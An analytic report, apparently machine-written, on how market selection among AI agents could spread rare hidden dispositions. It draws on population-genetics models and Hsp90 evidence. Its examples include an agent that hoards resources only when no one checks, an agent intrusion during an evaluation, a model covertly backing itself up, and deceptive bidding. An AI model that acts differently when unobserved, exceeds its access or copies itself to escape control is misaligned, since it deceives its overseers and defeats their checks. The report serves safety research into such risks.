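# How economic selection could spread hidden dispositions through populations of AI agents

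## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

Economic selection among AI agents occurs when people, or programs acting for them, keep and copy the agents that earn money or win customers and drop the ones that do not. An AI agent is software that uses a large language model (a program trained to produce text) to take actions over many steps, such as placing an order, running code or bargaining with another agent. One hypothesis is that this selection could make a rare, unnoticed trait common, even though nobody designed it or asked for it. The reasoning is familiar from evolutionary biology, but whether it applies to software is an open question.

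Suppose that 10,000 agents trade computing time on an online exchange, each for a different small firm, and that all of them derive from three or four underlying models. All but one buy what their firm needs and sell what is left over. The other is a hoarder: whenever no one checks its holdings, it buys more than its firm can use and keeps it. For a year this has little effect, because computing time is cheap, the owner checks every day, and someone was checking during all of the vendor's tests before the sale. Then supply tightens, owners check less often, and a stock of computing time becomes worth far more than it cost. The hoarder becomes the top earner. Firms whose agents earn little replace them with copies of the top earners, and the next month there are five hoarders, then thirty. Hoarding spreads even though no owner wanted it, because the owners choose agents by their earnings.

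### Models, derivatives and dispositions

The underlying models in this hypothesis are base models, which are large models that a developer trains from scratch and others then adapt. Few organisations can afford to train the most advanced ones. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, though they note that newer developers have recently produced strong models more cheaply.

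A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further on new data, such as records of past trades. If a developer publishes a model's parameters (also called weights, the numbers learned in training), anyone can download and modify them. The modified copy is an open-weight derivative. The outermost layer is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent. Two agents can share a base model but differ in how it was modified and in their scaffolds.

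Hoarding could be in any of these layers. If it were in a base model, thousands of agents would have it from the start, and "one in 10,000" would be wrong. If it is in a fine-tune, it is copied with a large file of weights. If it is in a scaffold, it may be in a page of text, which an owner can copy in a second and rewrite almost as fast.

A disposition is an AI system's stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. The hoarder has its disposition all year, even in the months when it trades like everyone else. Hammond and colleagues use the word for character traits that affect how an agent pursues the goal it has been given, but that can be largely independent of that goal.

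Differences of this kind between variants are called hidden variation when copies inherit them but present conditions do not bring them out. Biologists use the term cryptic variation for genetic differences that have little or no effect under usual conditions but produce visible, heritable differences under rare ones. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues similarly that AI models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated that behaviour. The hoarder's disposition is hidden because the tests never created the condition that brings it out, not because the agent conceals it.

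### Lewontin's three conditions

*The Units of Selection* (1970), by the biologist Richard Lewontin, gives the standard short statement of when selection occurs: individuals vary, variants differ in their rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in these respects. The trading population may or may not meet each of these conditions.

| Condition | On the exchange | It fails if |
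|---|---|---|
| Variation | One agent hoards when unchecked, the others do not | All agents respond alike to the new conditions |
| Heredity | A copy of the hoarder also hoards | The habit depended on something that owners do not copy, such as one agent's accumulated memory |
| Differential copying | Owners copy high earners, and hoarders earn more | Owners choose agents by price or brand, or never replace them |

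Selection requires very little else. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes. He also didn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in an excess of nutrient broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, hoarders can gain share on a growing exchange even if no ordinary agent loses a customer. But competition without copying produces no selection, so Hammond and colleagues distinguish between the two, noting that competitive pressure can exist where adaptation is impossible.

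Some current practices already work this way. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) point to training loops that run many instances of a model and carry the rewarded ones forward, customers who give the next job to the instance that finished the last one, and platforms that cut off an instance for breaking a rule. They use "lineage" to mean a population of copies of an agent, which may be deployed instances of one model family or successive versions of one configuration. In this report, "lineage" has the slightly narrower meaning of a chain of variants, each copied with changes from the one before. A "round" is one cycle of competing, keeping, copying and dropping, and corresponds to a generation.

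In a 1985 restatement, reproduced in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the three conditions both necessary and sufficient. Philosophers have kept revising the wording, and *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) offers two new formulations, each for a different use. For the exchange, the larger gap is that the conditions don't determine which trait will spread or how fast.

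They also leave open what the "individual" is. Owners might copy prompts, whole agents or base models, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin described a mutant hereditary particle in the fungus *Aspergillus* that displaces the normal particle within a mixed fungus. A fungus with only the mutant particle dies, and a mixture persists. Hoarding agents could likewise take over within firms while those firms go bankrupt.

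### Four links

The hypothesis is a chain of four claims, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. Hidden variation exists. Some agents already carry a disposition that ordinary testing misses, and their copies inherit it. If the derivatives of a base model hardly differ in such ways, there is nothing to spread.
2. Autonomy or new incentives unmask it. Conditions change so that the hidden difference shows in behaviour. If the same conditions come up first in a test, the hoarder ends as a bug report.
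3. Markets copy its carriers more. Earnings have to depend on the disposition, and copying has to depend on earnings. A profitable hoarder at a firm that never replaces its agents leaves no descendants.
4. Copying outpaces removal. Owners, platforms and developers also delete, retrain and patch agents. If they catch hoarders faster than others copy them, the share of hoarders falls, however well hoarding pays.

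Unmasking is easy to imagine where people cannot keep watch. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. They expect one to emerge unplanned, with open borders to the human economy, and note that systems making thousands of decisions in an instant will often be beyond real-time human oversight. The hoarder on the invented exchange hoards when that oversight is missing. The hypothesis requires selection as well as trade, so "agent market" here means a setting in which agents gain or lose money or customers and someone keeps or copies the successful ones.

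Hoarding could spread even if the market doesn't reward it. If hoarders happened to bid faster, owners who copied fast bidders would spread hoarding too. Biologists call this a correlated response, a change in an unrewarded trait caused by selection on a linked trait. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their market charged agents for the length of their output, and accuracy collapsed as well.

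A disposition that succeeds less often can be copied more in the long run, as a model by Brennan and colleagues shows. In the model, all copies in a lineage face the same situation at the same time. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 percent of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20 percent, and copies that choose wrongly leave no descendants. A copy that always pursues the task succeeds 80 percent of the time, but a lineage made up only of such copies vanishes the first time the environment rewards conduct, on average after five generations. In the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, 80 percent of copies pursue the task and 20 percent obey the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

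The result depends on the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy faced an independent situation, always pursuing the task would be best. Applied to the exchange, the model suggests that how hoarders are removed may matter as much as the average rate of removal. When hoarders are caught one at a time, the lineage can keep spreading if the remaining ones earn enough. A purge that deletes every hoarder in the same week ends the lineage, however much it earned before. Real purges would miss some copies, unlike the all-or-nothing rule in the model, and a few survivors would be enough to restart the lineage.

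Who controls the copying also matters. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The exchange falls between the two because each owner chooses which agents to copy for one firm, without anyone making that choice for the whole market.

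### Selection, shared unmasking and learning

Suppose that after a year most agents on the exchange hoard. Selection is one of several possible explanations, and the others don't require a rare variant.

All 10,000 agents may have had the disposition from the beginning, inherited from their base models. When supply tightens and the checks stop, they all start hoarding in the same week. This is shared unmasking, which doesn't require any agent to be copied. It is a real possibility because so many agents are built on a few base models, and Hammond and colleagues warn that agents with a common foundation share failure modes.

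Many agents can act alike without selection among them, as an episode in July 2026 illustrates. Brennan and colleagues report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in an evaluation at OpenAI joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents worked under similar conditions and exchanged messages on an improvised board. Brennan and colleagues mention no round in which anyone copied the successful agents. Common dispositions or mutual influence could explain why so many joined. The episode does not settle whether selection shaped the agents earlier, in training.

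Agents may also learn. An agent with a memory could notice that stock bought in March sells well in May and change its practice. It might even rewrite its own instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents did this, and deceptive bidding emerged from their own reflection. If every agent learns to hoard, the number of hoarders at the start has little effect on the number at the end.

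Selection can change a population without changing any agent in it, by increasing the share of hoarders. The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues isolates this process. The agents differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before any task). They had no memory, got no feedback and never learned how the market paid, so they could not adapt to its payment rule.

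Owners can store old copies of software agents, so they can test these explanations by taking a random sample saved before supply tightened and running it under the new conditions. If nearly all of the agents hoard immediately, the explanation is shared unmasking. If they trade normally at first and start hoarding after some weeks of experience, they are learning. If selection is the explanation, almost none of the saved agents will hoard, but the few that are ancestors of today's hoarders will do so immediately. The distinction matters because a developer can fix shared unmasking by repairing one base model, but would need to trace a lineage to address selection.

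Cases that mix learning and selection will be common. In the model by Brennan and colleagues, copies inherit what an agent has learned. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its release on the work of Müller and colleagues, also expects evolvable AI to pass on acquired traits. One agent could then learn to hoard and leave ten thousand descendants that hoard without having to learn it. Selection would spread this variant, but it would have arisen after conditions changed. In its strict form, the hypothesis concerns standing variation, the variation already present when selection changes. The starting frequency, which is the share of carriers at that moment, therefore matters a great deal to the hypothesis.

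Writers also differ on whether training counts as selection. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats reinforcement learning (training by reward) as selecting patterns of thought within a model. Hammond and colleagues liken training to the development of a single organism, and reserve the comparison with evolution for decisions about which models people use, copy or ban. The hypothesis follows the second usage and concerns how many copies there are of each finished variant.

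### Where the idea comes from

Economists described market competition as an evolutionary process well before anyone applied the idea to AI. Pilgrim and colleagues trace this view to Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, and cite a 1950 paper by Armen Alchian for the point that evolution can drive behaviour without individuals being aware of it. For AI, they cite Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that AI systems will come to meet Lewontin's conditions, though critics dispute how much this matters in practice. The part of the hypothesis about rare variants comes from biology. A population may already contain variants that suit conditions it has rarely or never met, so it can begin adapting without waiting for a new mutation.

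A recent online essay, bturtel's *Darwin's LLMs*, comes close to this combination. In its scenario, developers run millions of experiments and fine-tunes, each slightly different, until one model happens to acquire the habit of covertly backing itself up whenever it can. The variation is hidden and gives the model a copying advantage, but that advantage comes from the model's own escape rather than from a market.

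*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates how beliefs spread through a population of AI models. Each belief has a score on an alignment test and a separate true value for the world. Models that score well leave more descendants, so harmful beliefs that pass the test can spread. When a cluster of deceptive beliefs supplied one tenth of the starting pool, beliefs that were harmful but scored well made up about 32 percent at the end. The true rise is probably smaller than the difference between those figures, because the final count includes any belief with a positive score and a negative value, even some from a cluster labelled neutral. The simulations also select models with a test, whereas the hypothesis requires selection by a market.

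None of these works sets out all four links together. The hypothesis combines parts of them, and support for one part does not automatically extend to the next.

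## Population models: how fast a rare trait can become common

Population geneticists have asked since the 1920s how long a slightly favoured variant takes to become common, and how likely it is to vanish first. Their simplest models need only a few numbers, and the same arithmetic applies to bacteria and trading agents if they meet the models' assumptions. Several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI.

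### The odds rule

Let p be the share of agents on the exchange that hoard. The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional advantage in copying. If ordinary agents leave one copy each per round on average, hoarders leave 1 + s. An agent that its owner simply keeps counts as one copy. After a round, the number of hoarders is proportional to p(1 + s) and the number of other agents to 1 − p. Dividing the first by the second gives the new odds of hoarding:

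new odds = (1 + s) × p/(1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds by 1 + s, and t rounds multiply them by (1 + s)^t. Biologists often write the same rule as the change in the share p per generation, sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp). *Carry‐over effects and fitness trade‐offs in marine life histories* uses this form.

Half of the agents hoard when the odds reach 1, which takes ln((1 − p)/p) / ln(1 + s) rounds, where p is the starting frequency of hoarders. For one hoarder in 10,000 agents and s = 0.1, that is 9.21/0.0953, or about 97 rounds.

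| Starting frequency | s | Rounds to one half | With weekly rounds | With monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 189 | 3.6 years | 16 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 97 | 1.9 years | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 23 | 5 months | 1.9 years |
| 1 in a million | 0.05 | 283 | 5.4 years | 24 years |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 145 | 2.8 years | 12 years |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 34 | 8 months | 2.8 years |

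A trait that starts a hundred times rarer needs only 50% more rounds to become common, because the time depends on the logarithm of the starting frequency. Halving the selection coefficient s, by contrast, roughly doubles the time. Anyone forecasting the spread of a disposition should therefore put more effort into measuring the reward for it than into counting its first carriers.

The values of s in the table are illustrations. Pennings (2007), in *Models of adaptation and speciation*, calls an advantage of 10 percent very unrealistic for organisms and expects most to be below 1 percent. At that rate, a trait that starts at 1 in 10,000 would take more than 900 rounds to reach half the population. The hoarders on the invented exchange went from one to five to thirty in two months, so their s was 4 in the first month and 5 in the second. If their number grew fivefold every month, they would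 be half the population within six months.

Part of the gap arises because an agent's advantage in earnings can differ from its advantage in being copied. Suppose hoarders earn 50 percent more than other agents, but owners replace only a tenth of their agents each month and choose the replacements in proportion to earnings. Then s is about 0.05, not 0.5. If every owner instead copies the top earner, a 1 percent lead in earnings can produce a very large s.

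The early spread is also hard to notice. At s = 0.1, the share of hoarders takes 48 of the 97 rounds to reach 1 percent. An auditor who then drew 100 agents at random would have about a 37 percent chance of finding no hoarders. The next 48 or so rounds bring the share to one half.

### What hiding adds and what rare expression takes away

New carriers can appear before anyone rewards the trait, for instance because a fine-tuner's data happen to include examples of hoarding. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 ordinary agents becomes a carrier each round. If owners can see hoarding and copy carriers 5 percent less often, the carriers' share shrinks by 5 percent each round, while new carriers add 0.01 percentage points. The share stops changing at 0.0001/0.05, or 0.2 percent, an equilibrium biologists call mutation–selection balance.

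Nothing removes carriers whose disposition is hidden, so they accumulate. They make up about 1 percent of the population after 100 rounds and almost 10 percent after 1,000. In *Adaptation from standing genetic variation*, Barrett and Schluter (2008) list this kind of protection among the reasons a population may hold more unused variation than the simplest models predict.

Starting at a fivefold higher frequency does not greatly speed a trait's spread. Once the market rewards hoarding with s = 0.1, a trait at 0.2 percent needs 65 rounds to reach one half and a trait at 1 percent needs 48, so the higher start gained by hiding saves 17 rounds.

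A disposition that escapes testing because its trigger is rare may also spread slowly, since the trigger may still be rare once hoarding becomes advantageous. If hoarding gives a 50 percent advantage in only 1 percent of deals, the average s is about 0.005. Hoarders that start at 1 in 10,000 then need about 1,850 rounds to reach half the population, which is more than 35 years of weekly copying.

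Van Dyken and Wade (2010), in *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression*, analysed genes that every member of a population carries but only a fraction expresses. Selection on these genes is weaker, so harmful mutations build up and beneficial ones spread more slowly. Genome data provide some support for the build-up of harmful mutations. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* reports more variation in conditionally expressed genes than in genes expressed throughout the microbe's life cycle.

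Van Dyken and Wade also found that it makes little difference whether expression varies between places or between times. With a reward as large as 50 percent, though, timing matters somewhat. If a different 1 percent of hoarders profits in each round, the trait needs about 1,850 rounds. If all hoarders profit together in one round out of every hundred, it needs about 2,270. The average gain per round is the same in both cases, but a hundred compounded gains of 0.5 percent raise the hoarders' odds more than a single gain of 50 percent.

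The hypothesis is strongest for a disposition that shows rarely during testing and often afterwards. If unmasking raises the share of deals in which hoarding is profitable from 1 percent to 100 percent, s rises from 0.005 to 0.5, and the time the disposition takes to reach half the population falls from 1,850 rounds to 23. Any estimate of how fast it spreads must therefore include both how often the triggering condition will occur and how much hoarding earns when it does.

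### Early loss by chance

The odds rule treats a population as a continuous quantity, which fails when there is only one hoarder, because its firm may go bankrupt for unrelated reasons and end the lineage. Ronald Fisher began the analysis of such accidents in 1922, as *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* recounts. He saw that carriers of a very rare variant hardly affect one another, so one can follow each carrier's descendants separately.

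Pennings works through a simple case. Suppose every agent leaves either two copies or none. An ordinary agent has a 50 percent chance of leaving two, and the hoarder has a 55 percent chance, so the hoarder leaves 1.1 copies on average and s = 0.1. Let L be the probability that the hoarder's lineage eventually dies out. This happens if the hoarder leaves no copies, with probability 0.45, or if it leaves two and both of their lineages die out, with probability 0.55 × L². Solving L = 0.45 + 0.55L² gives L ≈ 0.82. A hoarder with a 10 percent advantage therefore has only an 18 percent chance of founding a lasting lineage.

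J. B. S. Haldane's approximation for this chance is 2s. According to *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026), the approximation requires s to be small and the number of copies per individual to follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern when many independent events each have a small chance of occurring. At s = 0.05, one hoarder has about a 10 percent chance. At s = 0.5, the approximation gives 100 percent, but the exact Poisson result is about 58 percent.

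For other patterns of copying, the chance is roughly 2s divided by the variance in the number of copies, a rule that also appears in *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models*. When Pennings kept the 10 percent advantage but let individuals leave either four offspring or none, the chance fell from 18 to 6 percent. A single hoarder with a modest advantage is therefore more likely to die out in a market that copies a few agents many times and drops the rest. Such a market favours the hoarder only if hoarding reliably puts an agent among the few that are copied.

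Starting with more carriers raises a trait's chance of surviving much more than it shortens the time the trait takes to become common. If each of twenty hoarders independently has a 10 percent chance of founding a lasting lineage at s = 0.05, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. But if all twenty run on one vendor's platform and the vendor keeps or deletes them together, they are closer to one independent trial than to twenty. Owners can also restore deleted agents from storage, a protection that organisms lack.

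### Variation already present and variation that has to arise

Hermisson and Pennings (2005), in *Soft Sweeps*, compared two routes to adaptation, from standing variation and from variants that arise only after conditions change. The paper also forms the first chapter of Pennings's thesis. In their model, a variant keeps arising at rate u while it is neutral or costs its carriers s_d. Then the environment changes and the variant gains an advantage s_b. The probability that copies from the old environment take over the population is approximately

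P = 1 − (1 + R)^(−Θ)

Hermisson and Pennings wrote the formula for organisms with two copies of each gene. For agents with a single version of the trait, Θ is 2Nu, or twice the number of new carriers per round, and R is 2N·s_b/(2N·s_d + 1). N is the effective population size, which is smaller than the headcount if copying is very uneven. R compares the new advantage (s_b) with the two things that kept the variant rare before, the old penalty (s_d) and chance.

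This example uses 10,000 agents and s_b = 0.05. The formula is reliable only for Θ below 1, so we assume new carriers arise at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per round, a tenth of the rate used above, which gives Θ = 0.2. If hoarding put its carriers at a 5 percent disadvantage in the old environment, R is about 1 and P is about 13 percent. If hoarding was hidden and carried no disadvantage, R is 1,000 and P is about 75 percent. Hiding saved only 17 rounds in the earlier example, but here it makes a takeover from existing copies almost six times as likely.

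At this rate, a new hoarder appears every ten rounds on average and has a 10 percent chance of founding a lasting lineage, so a successful one appears about once in 100 rounds. A population that starts without hoarders would need 138 rounds to reach the same 75 percent chance of a lasting lineage, but only 14 to match the penalised trait's 13 percent chance.

These figures overstate the hidden trait's chances among trading agents, because the formula assumes a population that has lived under the old conditions for a very long time. Hermisson and Pennings ran their simulations for 150,000 generations before changing the environment, and trading agents have no such history. If hoarding has been hidden for only 100 rounds, a branching-process calculation with the same numbers gives a chance of about 30 percent, still more than twice the penalised trait's chance.

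A population that starts without hoarders does not stay safe either. Hermisson and Pennings found that a new variant that will take over is at least as likely to arise during the time an existing variant needs to take over. In the example, the takeover lasts about 300 rounds, and the probability that a successful new hoarder appears in that time is about 95 percent. The old copies have a head start, however, and Barrett and Schluter note that they usually supply most of the final population when both old and new copies contribute.

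The distinction disappears if new carriers are common enough. *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation* argues that the fruit fly population is so large that it contains virtually every single-site mutation at any time. On the exchange, a rate of 1 in 10,000 per round would already produce a successful new hoarder every ten rounds or so. Hermisson and Pennings found that takeovers draw mainly on existing variants in two cases. In the first, the advantage is large and new carriers arise at a high rate, so successful copies are already present when the reward changes. In the second, the advantage is small and the variant did its carriers little harm before the change. Existing variants matter here because chance can easily eliminate a single new copy but is less likely to eliminate many. Hawkins, Bass and colleagues (2018) apply the same reasoning to pests in *The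 evolutionary origins of pesticide resistance*. They argue that a single new mutant is likely to emerge only if its advantage is large, whereas a variant already present in many individuals can spread with a smaller one.

Researchers disagree about how often the first route occurs in nature. In a "soft sweep", several copies of a variant contribute to its takeover, often copies that existed before the change. *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* finds that most of its candidate cases look like soft sweeps on existing variation. Harris, Sackman and Jensen (2018), in *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II*, checked three studies that had reported many soft sweeps, in humans, flies and HIV, and found extremely high rates of false positives. The formula can be correct for each route without showing which is more common.

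### Selection and faithful copying

Everything so far assumes that a copy of a hoarder also hoards. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect copying. Let z be an agent's trait value, which is 1 if it hoards and 0 if it does not. Let w be the number of copies it leaves, and d the average difference in trait value between those copies and the original. Then

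change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·d)/w̄

where w̄ is the average number of copies. The first term is selection: it is positive when agents with the trait leave more copies. For hoarders that leave 1 + s copies, it equals sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp), which is the odds rule again. The second term is transmission, the average change between original and copy, weighted by the number of copies. The equation is an identity and holds for any population, so it predicts nothing until someone supplies values for both terms.

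Small errors in transmission can stop a trait from spreading even when selection favours it. Suppose s = 0.1 but 5 percent of the copies of hoarders lose the habit, perhaps because an owner moves the scaffold to a different base model. While hoarders are rare, their share grows by a factor of 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, per round. Growth stops when hoarders reach 45 percent, where copying losses cancel the advantage. If 10 percent of copies lose the habit, the factor is 0.99 and hoarding declines from the start.

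Deliberate removal has a similar threshold. If owners catch and delete a fraction c of hoarders each round, the odds are multiplied by (1 + s)(1 − c). Hoarding declines when c is greater than s/(1 + s), which is about 9 percent per round for s = 0.1 and one third for s = 0.5. The fourth link of the hypothesis, that copying outpaces removal, holds only when c is below this threshold. A detection programme that easily controls a weakly rewarded disposition may therefore fail to control a strongly rewarded one.

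Learning also belongs in the transmission term. If 1 percent of ordinary agents discovered hoarding in each round and passed it on, half of the population would hoard after 69 rounds, even if hoarders had no copying advantage. Selection with s = 0.1 would take longer to reach half from a start of 1 in 10,000. Shared unmasking also appears in the transmission term if z records what agents do, but it appears in neither term if z records the disposition they had all along.

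More faithful copying can make a variant less likely to survive. *Evolutionary Rescue Through Partly Heritable Phenotypic Variability* (Carja and Plotkin, 2019) models a declining population in which carriers of one gene can be in a beneficial or a harmful state. Offspring keep the parent's state with some probability and otherwise draw one at random. If the first carrier was in the beneficial state, more faithful inheritance always raised the chance that the gene would rescue the population. If it began in the harmful state, an intermediate degree of faithfulness worked best, because some descendants had to switch to the beneficial state before the lineage died out. The same could apply to AI agents whose habits depend partly on accumulated memory.

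### Traits that spread with a rewarded trait

Hoarding could also spread as a correlated response, for instance because hoarders happen to bid fast. The standard formula comes from *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, which Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists the changes in the traits' averages over one generation. β lists the selection gradients, each of which is the effect of one trait on relative reproductive success when the others are held constant. G is a table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. If the market rewards only fast bidding, with gradient β₁, average hoarding changes by G₂₁β₁, where G₂₁ is the heritable covariance between hoarding and fast bidding.

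Suppose that 20 percent of agents bid fast, 1 percent hoard, and half of the hoarders bid fast. The covariance between the two traits is 0.005 − 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.003. If fast bidders are copied 10 percent more often than other agents, β₁ is about 0.098, and hoarding rises from 1 percent to about 1.03 percent in one round. If the covariance were negative, hoarding would become less common.

The formula describes one round of selection, and G changes as selection proceeds. In this example, hoarders are 2.5 percent of fast bidders. Once fast bidders have replaced everyone else, hoarders are 2.5 percent of the whole population and the correlated response ends. Linkage alone can never raise a disposition above its share within the lineages that the market rewards. This limit is low if many unrelated agents bid fast, but it can be 100 percent if every successful fast bidder descends from one fine-tune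 that also hoards.

Sexual reproduction keeps breaking up such associations by recombining genes. Copying an entire agent copies all of its dispositions together, so a linked trait becomes more common along with the rewarded one until something separates them. An owner who transfers only the bidding prompt to another agent may not transfer the tendency to hoard. Whether the linked trait was hidden could also matter. Stephan (2021), in *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection*, found that the spread of a favoured gene removes relatively less variation at a neighbouring site in mutation–selection balance than at a neutral one.

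### When hoarding pays only while rare

Hoarders affect one another's profits, so a constant s is only a convenient assumption. A stock of computing time fetches a high price because other firms have run short. If many agents hold stocks, they compete to sell them and the price falls.

Suppose that s = 0.5 × (1 − 10p), where p is the fraction of agents that hoard. Then s falls from about 0.5 when hoarding is very rare to zero when a tenth of agents hoard, and is negative above that. Starting from 1 in 10,000, hoarding reaches 5 percent in about 17 rounds. With a constant s of 0.5 it would take 16, so someone watching the early growth could hardly tell the two cases apart. Growth then slows, and hoarding reaches 9 percent around the 21st round and settles at 10 percent, where hoarders and other agents do equally well. With a constant s of 0.5, hoarders would be in the majority by the 23rd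 round.

Hoarding could also be unprofitable when rare but profitable when common. Driving up the price of computing time might take several hundred hoarders, each of which would lose money alone. While hoarding is rare, s is then negative and selection removes the first hoarder. Hoarding could start only if many agents changed together, for instance through an update to a shared base model.

### Assumptions that may fail for AI agents

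Shared base models cause a more general problem for these calculations. Geneticists usually assume that new carriers arise independently, one at a time. On the exchange, one dataset with examples of hoarding could go into a hundred fine-tunes in the same week. An average of one new carrier per round may then mean a hundred every hundredth round and none in between. If those hundred went to separate firms, at least one would almost certainly found a lasting lineage at s = 0.05. If the disposition is in the base model itself, the odds rule is irrelevant.

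Changes to agents are also directed, whereas mutation in the genetic models, as Pennings stresses, creates variants independently of what selection favours. Developers train agents to imitate the highest earners and train against whatever causes complaints. The rate at which new hoarders arise may therefore jump as soon as hoarding becomes profitable, or drop to zero once a customer objects. The comparison with learning suggests that either change can matter more than selection. When hoarders are rare, turning 1 percent of ordinary agents into hoarders each round has a larger effect than a 10 percent copying advantage.

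A new base model can cut the spread of hoarding short. Suppose every firm changes its base model once a year and the habit does not survive the change. Weekly copying allows 52 rounds between changes. If hoarders start as 1 in 10,000 agents, they reach only 1.4 percent by the end of the year at s = 0.1, but take over long before then at s = 0.5. For hoarders to reach one half within the year, s must be at least 0.19 with weekly rounds. With monthly rounds, s must be at least about 1.15, which means hoarders must leave more than twice as many copies as other agents in every round.

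A less complete replacement acts like a bottleneck, a sharp fall in population size. In the formula of Hermisson and Pennings, a cut to one hundredth of the original size, with no recovery, divides R by 100. For the trait that had been hidden for a very long time, this lowers the chance of takeover from existing copies from 75 to about 38 percent. But if the few agents that firms carry over happen to include a hoarder, hoarders suddenly make up a much larger share of the population. And if the hoarding comes from the scaffold, firms may move that scaffold unchanged onto each new base model, so the effects of each round of selection accumulate across replacements.

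## Biological evidence: hidden variation released and selected

The population models assume that hidden carriers exist. Biologists test whether real populations contain them by disturbing an organism's development or changing its surroundings, then looking for inherited differences that did not show before. Some populations held a great deal of hidden variation, but in others an unfamiliar environment revealed very little.

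### Hsp90 and the release of hidden traits

The protein Hsp90 helps many other proteins fold and stay stable. Fruit flies die if both copies of their Hsp90 gene are damaged, but can survive with one damaged copy and about half the normal Hsp90 activity. According to *Organismal Roles of Hsp90*, geneticists studying cell signalling came across such surviving mutants and noticed that some of their offspring had deformities, in different body parts depending on the rest of the fly's genes.

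In *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution* (1998), Rutherford and Lindquist crossed Hsp90 mutants with flies from standard laboratory strains. About 1.7 percent of the cross-bred strains had defects, including missing eyes, deformed abdomens and misshapen legs and wings, according to a summary in Gene Whisperer's *These master proteins protect us from deadly mutations* (2026). One damaged gene would be unlikely to cause so many unrelated defects by itself. Rutherford and Lindquist concluded that normal-looking flies already carried hidden variants for all these defects, and that Hsp90 had kept the variants from showing. They compared the protein to a capacitor, which stores and releases electric charge.

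Breeding from the abnormal flies raised the share with a given defect over the generations, and the defect went on appearing after Hsp90 function returned to normal. The usual explanation is that a defect appears when a fly carries a threshold number of genetic variants, and that impairing Hsp90 lowers the threshold. Suppose a wing deforms if a fly carries ten variants of small effect, or only five when Hsp90 is impaired, and most flies carry two or three. Impairing Hsp90 deforms the wings of the few flies with five, and crossing these produces some offspring with six or seven. After enough generations some flies carry ten, and their wings deform even when Hsp90 works normally.

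A similar process on the trading exchange would turn agents that hoard when unchecked into agents that always hoard, which would make them easier to catch. But the change in the flies happened through sexual reproduction, which combines variants from two parents in one offspring. Owners who copy whole agents do not combine variants this way, so there is less reason to expect their agents to start hoarding all the time.

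Impairing Hsp90 might create new variants instead of exposing old ones. Specchia and colleagues linked the loss of Hsp90 to the movement of transposons, stretches of DNA that insert themselves in new places and can damage genes there. *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* argues that this doesn't overturn the earlier findings, because it seems to take a much larger loss of Hsp90 to make transposons move than to reveal hidden variation. Halving the protein's activity, as Rutherford and Lindquist did, appears to cause no new mutations.

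Sollars, Lu and colleagues (2003), in *Evidence for an epigenetic mechanism by which Hsp90 acts as a capacitor*, found that an abnormal eye in flies persisted for generations after Hsp90 recovered. They traced it to a heritable change in chromatin, the packaging of DNA that affects which genes are active, and concluded that Hsp90 works through both genetic and epigenetic mechanisms. The AI hypothesis has the same ambiguity, because if agents learn to hoard during a shortage and owners copy their memories, hoarding could spread without having been a hidden disposition.

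Being eyeless gave the flies no advantage, so the fruit fly experiment is little evidence of whether hidden traits can be useful. In *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that many traits seen in such experiments are harmful, but describe an exception. They disrupted Hsp90 in flour beetles, either with a chemical inhibitor or by silencing its gene, and both methods produced beetles with smaller eyes. The trait persisted in later generations without further disruption, and it raised the beetles' fitness under constant light.

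Mexican caves offer a natural setting for such a change. The fish *Astyanax mexicanus* has lost its eyes there, while its relatives at the surface still have them. Rohner and colleagues (2013) inhibited Hsp90 in surface fish. *Evidence for late Pleistocene origin of Astyanax mexicanus cavefish* reports that eye size then varied more, and that selection produced fish whose eyes stayed small even with Hsp90 active. Cave water may itself trigger this increase in variation. *Tenth International Symposium on the Hsp90 chaperone machine* describes a stress response in the fish to the water's low conductivity.

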